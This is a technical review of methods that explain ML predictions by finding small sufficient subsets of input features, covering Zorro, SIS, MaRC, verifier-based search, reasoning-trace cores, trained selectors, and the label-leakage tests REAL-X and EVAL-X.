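*Zorro* (Funke, Khosla and colleagues, 2021) combines stability with sufficiency and size to explain graph neural networks, which classify items using their own features and those of linked items. One of its datasets, Cora, contains 2,708 papers linked by citations, and the network predicts each paper's topic. An explanation is a set of papers and a set of features.

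They define three properties:

- Validity is 1 if the explanation alone keeps the prediction when zeros replace everything else, and 0 if it doesn't.
- Sparsity is the entropy of the explanation's weights. For a plain subset of k equally weighted items, this is ln k, so lower values mean shorter explanations.
- Stability is 1 / (1 + Var(validity)), where the variance is over random replacements for everything outside the explanation.

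An explanation can be valid only because the features it leaves out are set to exactly zero. Suppose a network outputs 1 whenever four values add up to at least zero. An empty explanation sets all four to zero, and it is valid because the network outputs 1. Changing one of the zeros to −1 makes the sum negative, so the explanation is no longer valid.

If a share p of random replacements keep the prediction, the variance in the stability formula is p(1 − p), so an explanation that keeps the prediction 2% of the time is rated as stable as one that keeps it 98% of the time. Both score 0.98, where the lowest possible score is 0.80, and an explanation that never keeps the prediction gets the highest possible score. Funke and colleagues therefore optimise p itself, which they call RDT-Fidelity. It is a form of probabilistic sufficiency in which each missing value is drawn at random from the same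 column of the data.

RDT stands for rate-distortion theory, which studies how short a message can be if the receiver may reconstruct the original with a limited amount of error. Here the explanation is the message, the receiver fills in the rest at random, and an error is a changed prediction. The aim is

smallest S such that p ≥ a chosen target

Finding the true minimum is too hard in general, so Zorro adds one paper or one feature at a time. At each step, it tries the ten most promising candidates of each kind, estimates p from 100 random replacements, and keeps the best. It stops once p passes the target.

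The table gives averages over 300 papers in Cora for one type of network. GNNExplainer learns a weight for every feature and link, PGM fits a simpler model to the network's behaviour, and Grad uses gradients.

| Method | Size (features) | Size (papers) | Validity | RDT-Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GNNExplainer | 7.27 | 2.48 | 0.89 | 0.71 |
| PGM | – | 2.06 | 0.89 | 0.84 |
| Grad | 4.08 | 2.48 | 0.26 | 0.15 |
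| Empty explanation | – | – | 0.22 | 0.15 |
| Zorro, target 0.85 | 1.91 | 1.28 | 1.00 | 0.87 |
| Zorro, target 0.98 | 2.69 | 1.58 | 1.00 | 0.97 |

GNNExplainer's 7.27 is the logarithm of 1,433, the number of features in the dataset, so it spread its weight almost evenly over all of them. Zorro's 1.91 corresponds to about seven features. Raising the target from 0.85 to 0.98 roughly doubled that number, so greater stability made the explanations less sparse. Zorro had an advantage on RDT-Fidelity because it optimises that score, but it also did best on validity, which it doesn't optimise directly.

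### Stable explanations can be wrong

A method that highlights the first three words of every review has perfect rerun stability without using the model at all, and perfect input stability as long as the edits leave those words alone. Conti and colleagues prove that their own measure similarly reaches its maximum for any method whose scores converge to arbitrary but distinct constants. Returning the entire input is stable in all three senses but explains nothing.

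Weinbauer and colleagues discuss a minimum requirement that explanations for different classes be distinct. A method that always returns the same words fails this requirement. But they note that it still permits pathological explanations. For example, a method could pass by highlighting "the" in every positive review and "a" in every negative one.

Added-feature stability does involve the model, but it can also be high for bad subsets. Jin and colleagues compare the prediction after each addition with the prediction from S, not with the prediction from the full input. If the model labels a photo "goldfish" but predicts "axolotl" from S and after every addition to S, the stability rate is 1. Their tests of mild smoothing used randomly chosen subsets, so the improvement came from the model becoming less sensitive, not from better explanations. At the extreme of ρ = 0, the model gives the same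 output for every input, so every subset is perfectly stable.

A test by Funke and colleagues shows that the stability and correctness of explanations can be only loosely related. They planted small house-shaped patterns in an artificial graph and measured correctness as the share of items in each explanation that belonged to the pattern. Zorro did well on both measures, with 95% of its items correct and a stability score (RDT-Fidelity) of 0.91 at the lower target. But a gradient method got 89% right with an RDT-Fidelity of 0.56, barely above the 0.55 of an empty explanation, while PGM got 75% right with 0.81. The planted pattern is an imperfect standard of correctness, since Grad scored 94% on a network that had hardly begun training and could not yet have learned the pattern.

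### When the explanation should change

An accurate explanation has to change when the basis for the model's decision changes. Suppose a lender's model rejects applicants who earn more than $50,000 if their debts are too high, and rejects those who earn $50,000 or less if they haven't been in their job long enough. An applicant with large debts and a new job earns $50,100. If that income falls by $200, the decision is still "deny", but the reason changes from debt to job tenure. A perfectly stable method would give the same reason in both cases, so it would be wrong in at least one.

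Conti and colleagues describe earlier work that objected to input stability because it assumes that the model treats similar inputs similarly. That work proposed dividing the change in the explanation by the change in the model's output or internal representation, instead of the change in the input. Using the output would not help the lender, because the output is "deny" both times. Using the internal representation might help, if switching from one rule to the other changes that representation.

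Retraining raises the same issue when two features carry nearly the same information. One version of a model may rely on a customer's income and the next on their tax payments, so a faithful explanation has to change too. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that no ranking of such features can be faithful to a single model, stable under retraining, and complete, meaning that it ranks every feature without ties. The most important feature changed in 68% of the 77 public datasets it examined. The paper proposes averaging over many trained models and reporting interchangeable features as tied. This gives up completeness and describes the group of models instead of the one in use.

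Differences between reruns can also be harmless. If a review praises the film twice, one run may return the first phrase and another run the second. Funke and colleagues found such separate explanations for the same prediction in their graphs, and a variant of Zorro looks for more after it finds the first. Showing a reader both phrases is more informative than forcing the method to choose the same one every time.

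## Searching for a small subset that preserves a prediction

Zorro builds an explanation by adding features one at a time. Other methods delete features from the whole input, adjust all the features at once, or use a formal verifier to check each deletion. The methods differ in how small a subset they can guarantee.

### Smallest and irreducible subsets

A sufficient subset is smallest if no other sufficient subset has fewer features. It is irreducible if dropping any single feature makes it insufficient. A smallest sufficient subset is always irreducible, but an irreducible subset can have more features than a smallest one.

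Suppose a lender's model approves anyone with at least 4 points, and an applicant has 4 points for income, 2 for savings and 2 for job tenure. If removed features count as zero, income alone is sufficient. Savings and tenure are also sufficient together, but not separately. A search that deletes income first will therefore end with two features instead of one.

An intermediate standard is subset-minimality, which a sufficient subset meets if removing any one or more of its features makes it insufficient. In the lending example, {savings, tenure} meets this standard too.

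### When adding a feature destroys sufficiency

Sufficiency is monotone if a sufficient subset always stays sufficient when features are added to it. Logical sufficiency is monotone because fixing more features can only shrink the set of inputs that must give the same prediction. When sufficiency is monotone, every irreducible subset is also subset-minimal. If dropping three features left a sufficient subset, adding two of them back would keep it sufficient, so the third could have been dropped alone and the original subset was not irreducible.

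Probabilistic sufficiency isn't monotone, and neither are tests that delete or mask features. In an invented example, a classifier labels the review "great, not boring" as positive, and a subset counts as sufficient if p(S) is at least 0.80.

| Words kept | p(S) | Sufficient? |
|---|---|---|
| great, not, boring | 0.90 | yes |
| great, boring | 0.45 | no |
| not, boring | 0.40 | no |
| great, not | 0.35 | no |
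| great | 0.95 | yes |
| not | 0.30 | no |
| boring | 0.10 | no |
| no words | 0.40 | no |

No single word can be deleted while preserving the prediction, so the full review is irreducible. But deleting "not" and "boring" together leaves "great", which is sufficient. A search that tests one deletion at a time and stops when all of them fail would return the whole review.

Real text has the same structure. Weinbauer and colleagues found that 21% of the snippets in SST-2, a set of human-labeled phrases from film reviews, appear whole inside another snippet with the opposite label. A classifier that labeled these snippets correctly would have to change its prediction as words were added. The share would differ for whole reviews, because SST-2 includes many fragments of its own sentences.

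*Locally-Minimal Probabilistic Explanations* (2023) points out that most algorithms for finding a subset-minimal explanation instead find an irreducible one, which is guaranteed to be subset-minimal only when sufficiency is monotone. The difference may be small in practice, since the irreducible subsets in the experiments of *On Computing Probabilistic Abductive Explanations* (2022) were usually subset-minimal too.

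For some models, irreducible subsets are also subset-minimal. *On Computing Probabilistic Explanations for Decision Trees* proves this for models in which changing a feature from 0 to 1 never turns a "yes" into a "no". Subercaseaux and colleagues extend the result to all linear models with independent features. In these models, adding a feature to the subset can still lower the probability, as their five-feature example showed, but deleting one feature at a time never stops at a subset that contains a smaller sufficient one.

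### How hard the exact search is

An input with n features has 2ⁿ subsets, which is about a million for 20 words and about 10³⁰ for 100 words. Testing the smallest subsets first helps only when a very small subset preserves the prediction. A 100-word review has about 79 million subsets of five words or fewer, and testing them all would take 22 hours at a thousand model runs per second.

Logical sufficiency is harder still, because the test of each subset must cover every completion. Bassan and colleagues summarise the main results in *Unifying Formal Explanations*. Finding the smallest logically sufficient subset is NP-hard even for a decision tree, so no known algorithm solves it in polynomial time. For neural networks it is Σ₂ᵖ-hard, which researchers believe is harder. With a neural network, even checking whether every completion of one candidate subset preserves the prediction is a hard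 problem.

Finding a subset-minimal explanation, rather than the smallest one, is fast for decision trees under logical sufficiency. Under probabilistic sufficiency it remains NP-hard even for trees, because sufficiency is no longer monotone. For neural networks and tree ensembles, Bassan and colleagues prove that unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a subset whose size is within any fixed multiple of the smallest.

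These results concern explanations of single predictions. Finding one set of features that works on average across a whole dataset is much easier. The average measures how often two random inputs that share those features get the same class. It never falls when features are added to the set, so greedy deletion finds a subset-minimal set in polynomial time. But this set describes the model's general behaviour, so a lender couldn't use it to explain a particular applicant's rejection.

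### Deleting features with a confidence threshold

*What made you do this?* introduced Sufficient Input Subsets (SIS), which needs nothing from the model except its outputs. The user chooses a threshold τ, the lowest confidence at which the decision still counts as made. The method then works as follows:

1. Mask each remaining feature in turn, and remove the one whose loss leaves the model's confidence highest. Masked features take their average value.
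2. Repeat until no features are left, recording the order.
3. Starting from the fully masked input, restore features in reverse order until the confidence reaches τ. The restored features are the first subset.
4. Mask that subset in the original input and search the remaining features for another, until the confidence on what is left falls below τ.

Ranking 100 words takes 100 + 99 + … + 1 = 5,050 model runs, which a GPU can process in 100 batches. Each subset is irreducible, because the method tried deleting each of its words on its own and even the best deletion fell below τ. It is also the smallest sufficient subset that the elimination passed through.

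Step 2 keeps removing features after the confidence first drops below τ, because the confidence may rise again. For example, with τ = 0.80, the method first removes "not" from "great, not boring", which lowers the confidence to 0.45. It then removes "boring", which raises the confidence to 0.95, and finally "great". When the method restores features in reverse order, "great" comes first and is enough on its own to exceed τ. Feng and colleagues' input reduction, by contrast, stops before the prediction changes.

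Continuing to remove words doesn't always work. If "not, boring" had scored 0.48 instead of 0.40, SIS would have removed "great" first. It would never have tested "great" alone, and would have returned all three words.

The paper argues for deleting features rather than adding them because deletion tests each feature together with the others that remain. For example, "not" and "boring" each lower the model's confidence that a review is positive, so a method that adds one word at a time might never try them together, even if "not boring" was the review's main praise.

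For models that apply an increasing function to a weighted sum of features, the first subset SIS finds is the smallest one that meets the threshold, and it never includes a feature that lowers the model's output. In the review "superb acting, slow ending", {superb} passes any threshold up to 0.97, so SIS does not add "slow".

SIS returns no subset if the model already reaches the decision on the fully masked input. This is sensible for default predictions, such as "no attack" in Carton and colleagues' Wikipedia comments. Weinbauer and colleagues describe an extreme case, a classifier that checks whether a network of nodes and links has no loops. Deleting parts of a loop-free network can't create a loop, so any fragment passes the deletion test and a single node counts as an explanation.

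Step 4 can reveal repeated evidence. One long beer review yielded three separate subsets for the model's positive prediction about aroma. But the subsets cannot share features, so SIS will miss an alternative explanation that reuses a word from an earlier one.

### Optimising a soft mask

The method of Brinner and Zarrieß, called MaRC, adjusts all the mask values together instead of testing subsets one by one. With λ for the mask values and b for the padding symbols, it builds two inputs:

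- kept text = λ·x + (1 − λ)·b
- discarded text = (1 − λ)·x + λ·b

The mixing uses embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words inside the model, so a value of 0.5 gives a point halfway between a word and padding. MaRC then minimises

−L(kept) + L(discarded) + a·(average λ)² − s·(average log σ)

L is the log-probability of the class being explained, and a and s are weights. The first term rewards sufficiency, the second rewards removing evidence from the discarded text, and the third penalises length. The last encourages smoothness through σ, which sets how far each word's influence spreads.

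To make neighbouring words tend to share a fate, MaRC gives each word i a strength wᵢ and a width σᵢ, and computes the mask value of word j from all of them:

λⱼ = sigmoid(sum over i of wᵢ · exp(−(i − j)² / σᵢ))

The sigmoid function turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. Suppose one word has a strength of 3 and all the others have a strength of zero. If the first word's width is 4, the word after it gets a mask value of 0.91. If the width is 0.5, the word after it gets 0.60, not far above the 0.50 it would get with no influence from the first word. The objective favours large widths, but a small width can still give a better overall result where a sharp boundary improves the other terms.

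Because the length penalty is squared, it does little to shorten explanations that are already short. Raising the average mask value from 0.1 to 0.2 adds 0.03a to the penalty, while raising it from 0.8 to 0.9 adds 0.17a.

MaRC runs the model on just two inputs per optimisation step, however long the text is, but it needs the model's gradients, which most commercial services don't provide. During the search, Brinner and Zarrieß add random noise to the inputs and set some mask values to 0 or 1 at random. They also found that momentum, which carries part of each optimisation step over into the next, was important for avoiding poor solutions.

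MaRC can fade out "not" and "boring" at the same time, which a search that deletes one word at a time cannot do. But because gradient descent follows small local improvements, it may still fail to reach "great", and the subset it finds may not be irreducible. The second term also works against finding the smallest subset. When a review repeats its praise, MaRC tends to keep both phrases, because discarding one raises L(discarded).

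Turning the mask into a list of words requires a cut-off, and the objective doesn't ensure that the words above the cut-off preserve the prediction by themselves. Anyone who wants a sufficient subset should therefore check by running the model on only those words.

### Deletion checked by a verifier

A formal verifier is a program that can prove that a network's prediction stays the same for every input in a given region. The region usually consists of all inputs in which the features outside S stay within a set distance of their original values, so the guarantee is weaker than logical sufficiency over all possible values.

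The standard search starts with every feature in S and uses the verifier to check, one feature at a time, whether the prediction would still hold if that feature could vary too. If it would, the search removes the feature from S. Otherwise, the feature stays. One pass is enough because this form of sufficiency is monotone. If a feature can't be freed while many others are fixed, it can't be freed later when fewer are. The result is subset-minimal after n queries, but each query is NP-hard, and the order of deletion affects the size of the result.

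In *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models*, Bassan and colleagues find the smallest subset for a restricted kind of network. A neural additive model has a small separate network for each feature and adds up their outputs:

score = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₙ(xₙ)

An additive model predicts "yes" if its score is at least zero. For an input with a "yes" prediction, let dᵢ be the most that changing feature i within the allowed distance can lower the score. A subset is sufficient exactly when the dᵢ of the features outside it sum to at most the score.

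When the features' effects on the score add up, the search reduces to sorting the features by effect. Suppose the prediction holds while the score stays above zero, the score is 5.5, and letting the four features vary can lower it by 5, 2, 2 and 1. Freeing the features with the smallest effects first lowers the score by at most 1 + 2 + 2 = 5, so only one feature has to stay fixed. Freeing the feature with an effect of 5 first leaves a margin of 0.5, so the other three have to stay fixed. Both subsets are subset-minimal, but the second is three times as large as the first.

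Computing each dᵢ exactly is usually infeasible. The algorithm instead uses the verifier to narrow a range for each one until the ranges no longer overlap and the features can be ordered. It can do this for all features in parallel, and each check involves only one small network. A binary search through the ordered list then finds how many features to keep, which takes about five checks of the whole model for 24 features.

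The table compares this algorithm with the standard search on three tabular datasets. The standard search ordered the features either as listed or by how sensitive the model was to each one. Each cell gives the average number of features kept, then the average time in seconds.

| Dataset | Additive-model algorithm | Standard, listed order | Standard, sensitivity order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast Cancer | 4.00 / 36 | 16.58 / 635 | 16.27 / 637 |
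| CREDIT | 3.76 / 133 | 12.42 / 474 | 3.82 / 408 |
| FICO HELOC (home loans) | 5.59 / 318 | 15.60 / 146 | 9.45 / 250 |

The new algorithm finds the minimum, so its subsets could not be larger than the standard search's, but the difference in size varied by dataset. On Breast Cancer, the standard search kept four times as many features as necessary. On CREDIT, a good deletion order removed almost all of the difference. The new algorithm was faster on two datasets and slower on the home-loan data.

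Bassan and colleagues also replaced each verifier query with 1,000 evenly spaced samples. This took five to seven seconds and gave even smaller subsets, but the verifier confirmed only 31% of them on CREDIT and 25% on the home-loan data, because the samples had missed values at which the prediction changed.

*Additive Models Explained* by Bassan and colleagues shows that finding the smallest subset takes polynomial time when each feature has only a few possible values, because a program can try every value. With continuous inputs, the problem remains coNP-hard for neural additive models. The 2026 algorithm reduces the number and size of the verifier's tasks, but each task can still be hard.

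Additive models also rule out interactions, such as a debt that matters only when income is low. Refaeli, Elboher and colleagues (2026), in *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?*, prove that allowing interactions among even a small fixed number of features makes the problem Σ₂ᵖ-hard again, as it is for general networks. They then give two ways to make the search efficient again, as measured by the number of verifier and solver calls.

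One approach is to limit how the interactions overlap. The algorithm merges interactions that share features into groups, and if every group is small, it can treat each group like a single feature in an additive model. The other approach is to require a stricter form of sufficiency, in which each interaction term can use a different value for the same missing feature. Suppose one term contributes −2 when a missing feature is 0 and 3 when it is 1, and another contributes 3 and −2. The total is 1 either way, so the missing feature can't change the prediction. But the stricter test adds the lowest value of each term and gets −4, so it rejects the subset.

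Refaeli and colleagues tested both on nine tabular datasets, letting features change by at most 0.1. With limited overlap, their algorithm found the smallest explanations on average for all nine. On the home-loan data, it kept 21% of the features, while the standard searches kept 55% and 62%. The gain was negligible on California housing prices (15.7% against 15.8%). The stricter test gave the smallest explanations on average for only four datasets, but it was faster than the standard searches on eight.

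### Using failed subsets to shorten the search

If sufficiency is monotone, one failed test can rule out many candidates, since no part of an insufficient subset can be sufficient. Xing and Lagniez (2026) use this in *MiSS* to explain models that classify 3D objects from point clouds. They divide the object into regions and replace those outside the candidate subset S with random patches taken from realistic shapes. They use a logic solver to propose subsets and run the model repeatedly to test each one for probabilistic sufficiency.

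When a subset fails, MiSS excludes all of its subsets from the search. This rule depends on monotonicity, which Xing and Lagniez state as an assumption. They acknowledge that without it, checking single deletions shows only that no single region can be removed. In the "great, not boring" example, the failure of {great, boring} would rule out {great}. MiSS would avoid this error because it tests every region on its own at the start, but it could miss a sufficient pair inside a failed group of three. Its guarantee of a minimum size therefore also requires monotonicity, which random replacement doesn't ensure.

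### Minimal cores of reasoning traces

Language models often write out steps before they answer a question. *Uncovering the Representation Geometry of Minimal Cores in Overcomplete Reasoning Traces* (Chowdhury and Manocha, 2026) treats these steps as the features. The model receives the question and a subset of its steps, and the subset is sufficient if the model gives the same answer, correct or not, as it did with all the steps. The smallest sufficient subset is the minimal core.

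Their main method is greedy deletion. In each round, it tries removing each remaining step in turn, then makes the deletion with the least estimated harm among those that preserve the answer. It stops when any further deletion would change the answer. They ran it on traces from GPT-5 and three open models. The table gives the range across the four models.

| Benchmark | Steps removed | Original answer kept |
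|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (arithmetic) | 51–61% | 90–96% |
| StrategyQA (everyday reasoning) | 50–60% | 88–95% |
| MATH500 (advanced maths) | 41–53% | 84–90% |
| AMC23 (competition maths) | 39–52% | 81–90% |
| GPQA-Diamond (expert science) | 36–49% | 76–84% |
| AIME24 (competition maths) | 34–47% | 77–85% |

On average, the method removed 46% of the steps, and the model kept its original answer in 86% of cases. When Chowdhury and Manocha removed 40% of the steps on four of the benchmarks, the model kept its answer 84% of the time with greedy deletion and 57% with random deletion. When they required the model's probabilities for all the possible answers to stay close to the original ones, not just the top answer to stay the same, they could remove only 34% to 39% of the steps, depending on the tolerance.

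Greedy deletion removes a step only if the answer stays the same, and Chowdhury and Manocha prove that the final subset must then preserve the answer. By that proof, the 86% figure should be 100%, and the paper doesn't explain why it is lower.

Random variation in the models' output is the most likely cause. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, and a low "temperature" setting reduces this randomness without eliminating it. A subset could pass the check during the search and then lead to a different answer when the model runs again for the final measurement. The search makes lucky passes more common because it tries many deletions and keeps only those that succeed. Consistent with this, the answer survived in 91% of easy problems but only 69% of hard ones, where a model's answers probably vary more from run to run.

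Alternatively, greedy deletion may have removed some steps without the check that the proof assumes. It kept the answer 84% of the time with 40% of the steps removed and 79% with half removed, and either missing checks or random variation could produce that decline. Running each model again on its own full trace could help tell the two apart. If the models repeated their original answers only about 86% of the time, random variation could account for the whole shortfall.

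The 46% could be too high or too low. It includes steps from cases where the shortened trace changed the answer, which inflates it, but greedy deletion can stop at an irreducible subset that contains a smaller core, which lowers it. The average trace had about ten steps, so an exact search would need only about 1,000 checks, compared with at most 55 for greedy deletion. Running an exact search on a sample of traces would show how far the greedy cores are from the minimum size.

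It would also help to test whether the model can answer with no steps. One of the paper's examples asks for 2x when x + 5 = 12, and the reported core contains two of the four steps. A capable model could probably answer that from the question alone, and if so, the true minimal core is empty. One of the four steps also states the answer, 14, so a subset containing it could be sufficient just because the model copies the number.

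Chowdhury and Manocha claim only that a core shows which written steps are enough for the model to give the same answer when it reads them, not that deleting steps reveals the model's internal computation. Greedy deletion may remove a step that helped the model when it first worked out the answer, because the later steps that remain could already contain that step's result.

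## Training a model to select the subset

A search has to start again for every input. A trained selector instead learns from many examples which features to keep, then returns a subset for each new input in a single run. But it learns to lower its training loss, and it may do that without picking out the evidence.

### Select, then predict

Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2016), in *Rationalizing Neural Predictions*, introduced the select-then-predict design for text. They trained it on beer reviews whose writers had also rated each beer's appearance, smell and palate. The selector gives every word a probability of being kept and draws a mask z from these probabilities. The predictor receives only the kept words and outputs a rating ŷ. Training minimises the average of

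cost = (ŷ − y)² + λ₁·(words kept) + λ₂·(switches between kept and dropped words)

where y is the reviewer's own rating. Nobody has to mark the evidence. The first term rewards sufficiency, the second penalises length, and the third favours whole phrases. Lei and colleagues set λ₂ to twice λ₁ in their main test. A four-word phrase in the middle of a review then costs 4λ₁ + 2λ₂ = 8λ₁, while four scattered words cost 4λ₁ + 8λ₂ = 20λ₁.

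Here, a subset is sufficient if it is enough to predict the true rating. The predictor never receives the full text, so there is no p(x) for the subset to match.

Lei and colleagues tested the selections on 994 reviews in which people had labelled what each sentence was about. When the selector kept 14% of the words to predict the appearance rating, 96% of the kept words came from sentences about appearance. When it kept 7%, the figures were 95% for smell and 80% for palate. Choosing words by attention gave 81% for appearance, 88% for smell and 65% for palate. This is a fairly loose test of plausibility, since any word in the right sentence counts as correct.

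### Why in-or-out choices are hard to train

Gradient descent adjusts each parameter according to how the loss changes when that parameter changes slightly. But the mask either includes or excludes each word, so a slight change to the selector usually leaves the mask, and therefore the loss, unchanged. Averaging the loss over all possible masks would solve this, but an average beer review has 145 words and so more than 10⁴³ possible masks.

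Lei and colleagues instead drew a few masks at a time and used REINFORCE, as Atanasova and colleagues later did:

gradient ≈ average of cost(z) × gradient of log p(z | x)

Descending this gradient makes high-loss masks less likely. The estimate is noisy because each mask gets a single loss value, which doesn't show which words helped. The selections were poor in the first rounds of training.

Many later methods make the choice differentiable. *Enhancing the Rationale-Input Alignment for Self-explaining Rationalization* (2023) says that methods commonly use Gumbel-softmax, which adds random noise to the selector's scores and turns them into values close to 0 or 1 that still change smoothly. *Learning with Latent Structures in Natural Language Processing* (2022), a survey, reports that a 2019 method of this general kind outperformed the original method.

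It is also difficult to train two models together when the only feedback is whether the final label was right. *Interpreting Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing* (2021) describes work that trains them separately for this reason. A strong sparsity penalty early in training can make things worse by trapping the selector in a poor solution. *Hide&Seek* therefore raises the weight gradually over T rounds of training:

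λ_t = (t/T)²·λ_max

Halfway through, the weight is a quarter of its final value.

### Sufficient subset training

Bassan and colleagues call the training method in *Explain Yourself, Briefly!* sufficient subset training (SST). Their single network, unlike Lei and colleagues' predictor, makes its prediction from the full input. Each training step works as follows:

1. Run the full input through the network, which outputs class probabilities and a score between 0 and 1 for every feature.
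2. Put every feature that scores at least 0.5 in S.
3. Replace the other features and run the network again.
4. Adjust the network to lower the loss.

loss = prediction loss + λ·(−log p(S)) + ξ·(sum of feature scores)

The first term, the prediction loss, compares the output of the first pass with the true label. The second is the faithfulness loss, and the last is the cardinality loss, which favours small subsets. Bassan and colleagues fixed λ at 1 and searched for a good value of ξ.

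Step 3 can use any of the three kinds of replacement that Bassan and colleagues distinguish: a fixed baseline, random values (probabilistic masking) or the worst case (robust masking). To find the worst case, they run an adversarial attack, which looks for small changes to the features outside S that would alter the prediction. In the main experiments, the attack could change each pixel by at most 0.12 on a scale from 0 to 1.

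The table shows results on handwritten digits (MNIST), two sets of photos (CIFAR-10 and ImageNet), film reviews (IMDB) and sentence pairs (SNLI). "Prediction kept" uses the removal rule from training. The last column compares accuracy with an ordinary classifier's, in percentage points.

| Task | Removal rule | Features kept | Prediction kept | Accuracy change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | robust | 1.42% | 99.28% | +0.15 |
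| MNIST | probabilistic | 0.65% | 99.11% | +0.36 |
| MNIST | baseline | 23.69% | 96.52% | −1.26 |
| CIFAR-10 | robust | 12.99% | 90.43% | −1.96 |
| ImageNet | robust | 0.46% | 80.88% | −4.7 |
| IMDB | baseline | 28.96% | 98.05% | −0.89 |
| IMDB | probabilistic | 49.7% | 95.67% | −0.87 |
| SNLI | baseline | 39% | 95.88% | −0.32 |
| SNLI | probabilistic | 53.69% | 95.35% | −0.61 |

The main advantage of training a model to select the subset is speed. On ImageNet, SST produced an explanation in about a ten-thousandth of a second, while three post-hoc methods took two to four and a half minutes on average. But training took about 80 hours instead of 21.

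The comparison of quality is less clear. With mask tokens on SNLI, the deletion search SIS kept only 12.74% of the words, but its subsets preserved 49.29% of predictions. SIS was applied to an ordinary classifier that had not been trained on masked sentences, so SST's better result may come from the classifier as much as from the choice of words.

The smallest MNIST subsets, about five pixels out of 784, are not sufficient on their own. Under the robust and probabilistic rules, the other pixels changed only slightly, so the digit was still visible. When Bassan and colleagues blacked out the other pixels instead, the prediction stayed the same 12% of the time for the robust model and 8% for the probabilistic one, which is close to chance for ten digits. Testing an empty subset under the same slight changes would show whether the five pixels contributed anything.

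Subsets that contain about half the input are also suspicious. On MNIST with baseline masking, Bassan and colleagues found that subsets settled at 50% of the pixels when ξ was close to zero, because the feature scores hardly moved from their random starting values. The faithfulness loss was still active, so it evidently did little to change the selection. Bassan and colleagues suggest that a random half of the pixels was already sufficient. The cut-off in step 2 may also be a cause, because it blocks the gradient unless the training code works around it. In one CIFAR-10 test, replacing pixels with values from the whole range produced subsets that contained 50.75% of the input but preserved only 15.95% of predictions.

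### What happens without a sparsity loss

In *Spatial Attention Noise Masking for Causally Sufficient Interpretability*, Formby, Wang and Smith (2026) tested what each term of such a loss contributes. Their selector gives every pixel a mask value between 0 and 1 and blends in random noise where the value is low. They train a classifier on both the masked and the full image. The loss has five equally weighted terms: classification of the full image, classification of the masked image, sparsity, smoothness, and consistency between the classifier's internal representations of the two images.

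The sparsity term pushes the mask values towards a target distribution with most values near 0 or 1. Formby and colleagues chose this target because a network can satisfy a simple penalty on the total of the mask values by dimming the whole image evenly.

They removed terms in turn on CIFAR-100, a set of small photos in 100 classes. The insertion score measures how quickly the model's confidence rises as pixels are added back in the order the mask ranks them.

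| Loss terms | Accuracy, full image | Accuracy, masked image | Insertion score |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five | 73.81 | 67.19 | 61.06 |
| No sparsity | 74.92 | 74.92 | 27.35 |
| Classification only | 75.00 | 75.03 | 27.81 |
| No smoothness | 74.60 | 67.33 | 58.88 |
| No consistency | 72.98 | 65.26 | 59.16 |
| No masked classification | 72.63 | 61.26 | 58.61 |

The two versions without the sparsity loss were the most accurate, but their masks were nearly uniform and kept the whole image, so they explained nothing. Adding the loss lowered accuracy on masked images by 7.7 points. The size of the drop depends on the task. On ImageNet, the full method's accuracy on masked images was only 2.2 points below an ordinary classifier's. The paper also credits the smoothness loss with improving predictions, but both accuracies were slightly higher without it.

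Formby and colleagues' claim that the masks guarantee what information the classifier had is too strong. The noise has the same average and spread as the original image, so it reveals overall brightness and contrast. The classifier also receives the outline of the mask, which comes from a network that received the entire image.

### When the choice of words gives away the answer

Suppose every review in an invented dataset starts with "The" and ends with "overall". A selector keeps the first word of positive reviews and the last word of negative ones, and puts a blank in place of each of the others:

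- "The acting was superb overall" becomes "The _ _ _ _"
- "The plot was dull overall" becomes "_ _ _ _ overall"

The predictor only has to learn that a selected first word means "positive" and a selected last word means "negative". If the selector classifies every review correctly, the predictor will always be right and can be fully confident while seeing only a fifth of the words. Yet "The" and "overall" appear in both kinds of review and carry no information about sentiment. The reader sees these words instead of "superb" and "dull", which the selector used to classify the reviews.

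This is label leakage, an extreme case of the problem that Jacovi and Goldberg raised about selectors. Training the selector and predictor together makes it possible, because the predictor can learn what the selector's choices mean. SST has the same weakness, since its network trains on inputs that it masked itself. Its faithfulness scores come from that same network, so they can't rule out leakage.

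### REAL-X and EVAL-X

Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues showed in *Have We Learned to Explain?* (2021) that leakage happens in practice. They trained L2X, the method from *Learning to Explain*, to keep a single pixel of each MNIST digit, and its predictor still identified 96% of the digits.

Their test, EVAL-X, uses a separate model that learns to predict the label from random subsets, each of which includes any given feature with probability 0.5. Random masks contain no information about the label, so the model can learn only from the features' values. After training, it receives the selector's subsets. In the review example, it would get "The" and output a probability of about 0.5.

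REAL-X builds the same safeguard into training. Its predictor learns from random subsets, and its selector then maximises the average of

log p(y | S) − λ·|S|

where p comes from that predictor. The selector can't develop a code with a predictor that never trains on its selections. As a control, Jethani and colleagues built BASE-X, which works like REAL-X except that the two models train together. They also tested INVASE, an earlier joint method that penalises size instead of fixing it. The table gives accuracy on MNIST, where a model with every pixel reached 97.8%.

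| Method | Its own predictor | EVAL-X |
|---|---|---|
| L2X | 96.0% | 11.4% |
| INVASE | 93.1% | 50.3% |
| BASE-X | 92.8% | 56.9% |
| REAL-X | 93.8% | 86.7% |

L2X's 11.4% accuracy is about what a model would get by always guessing the same digit. BASE-X encoded some digits, such as 1 and 7, by selecting few pixels or none.

The pattern was similar on chest X-rays, where the task was to tell enlarged hearts from normal ones. Every method's own predictor was at least 73% accurate, but accuracy under EVAL-X was 52% to 54% for the three joint methods, close to chance. Two radiologists also ranked the methods on 50 X-rays by whether the selected regions were enough for a diagnosis. REAL-X had an average rank of 1.08, and the next best, BASE-X, had 2.29. These rankings are useful evidence because a radiologist can't read a code that two networks developed in training.

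EVAL-X is itself an estimate. On data with 11 features, Jethani and colleagues could train a separate model for each of the 2,048 subsets, and EVAL-X's scores were only slightly lower than those models'. On MNIST images, however, a random mask almost always keeps between 340 and 440 pixels, so EVAL-X gets practically no training on very small subsets. The L2X result is still convincing, because one pixel can't distinguish ten digits, but smaller differences between methods are less certain.

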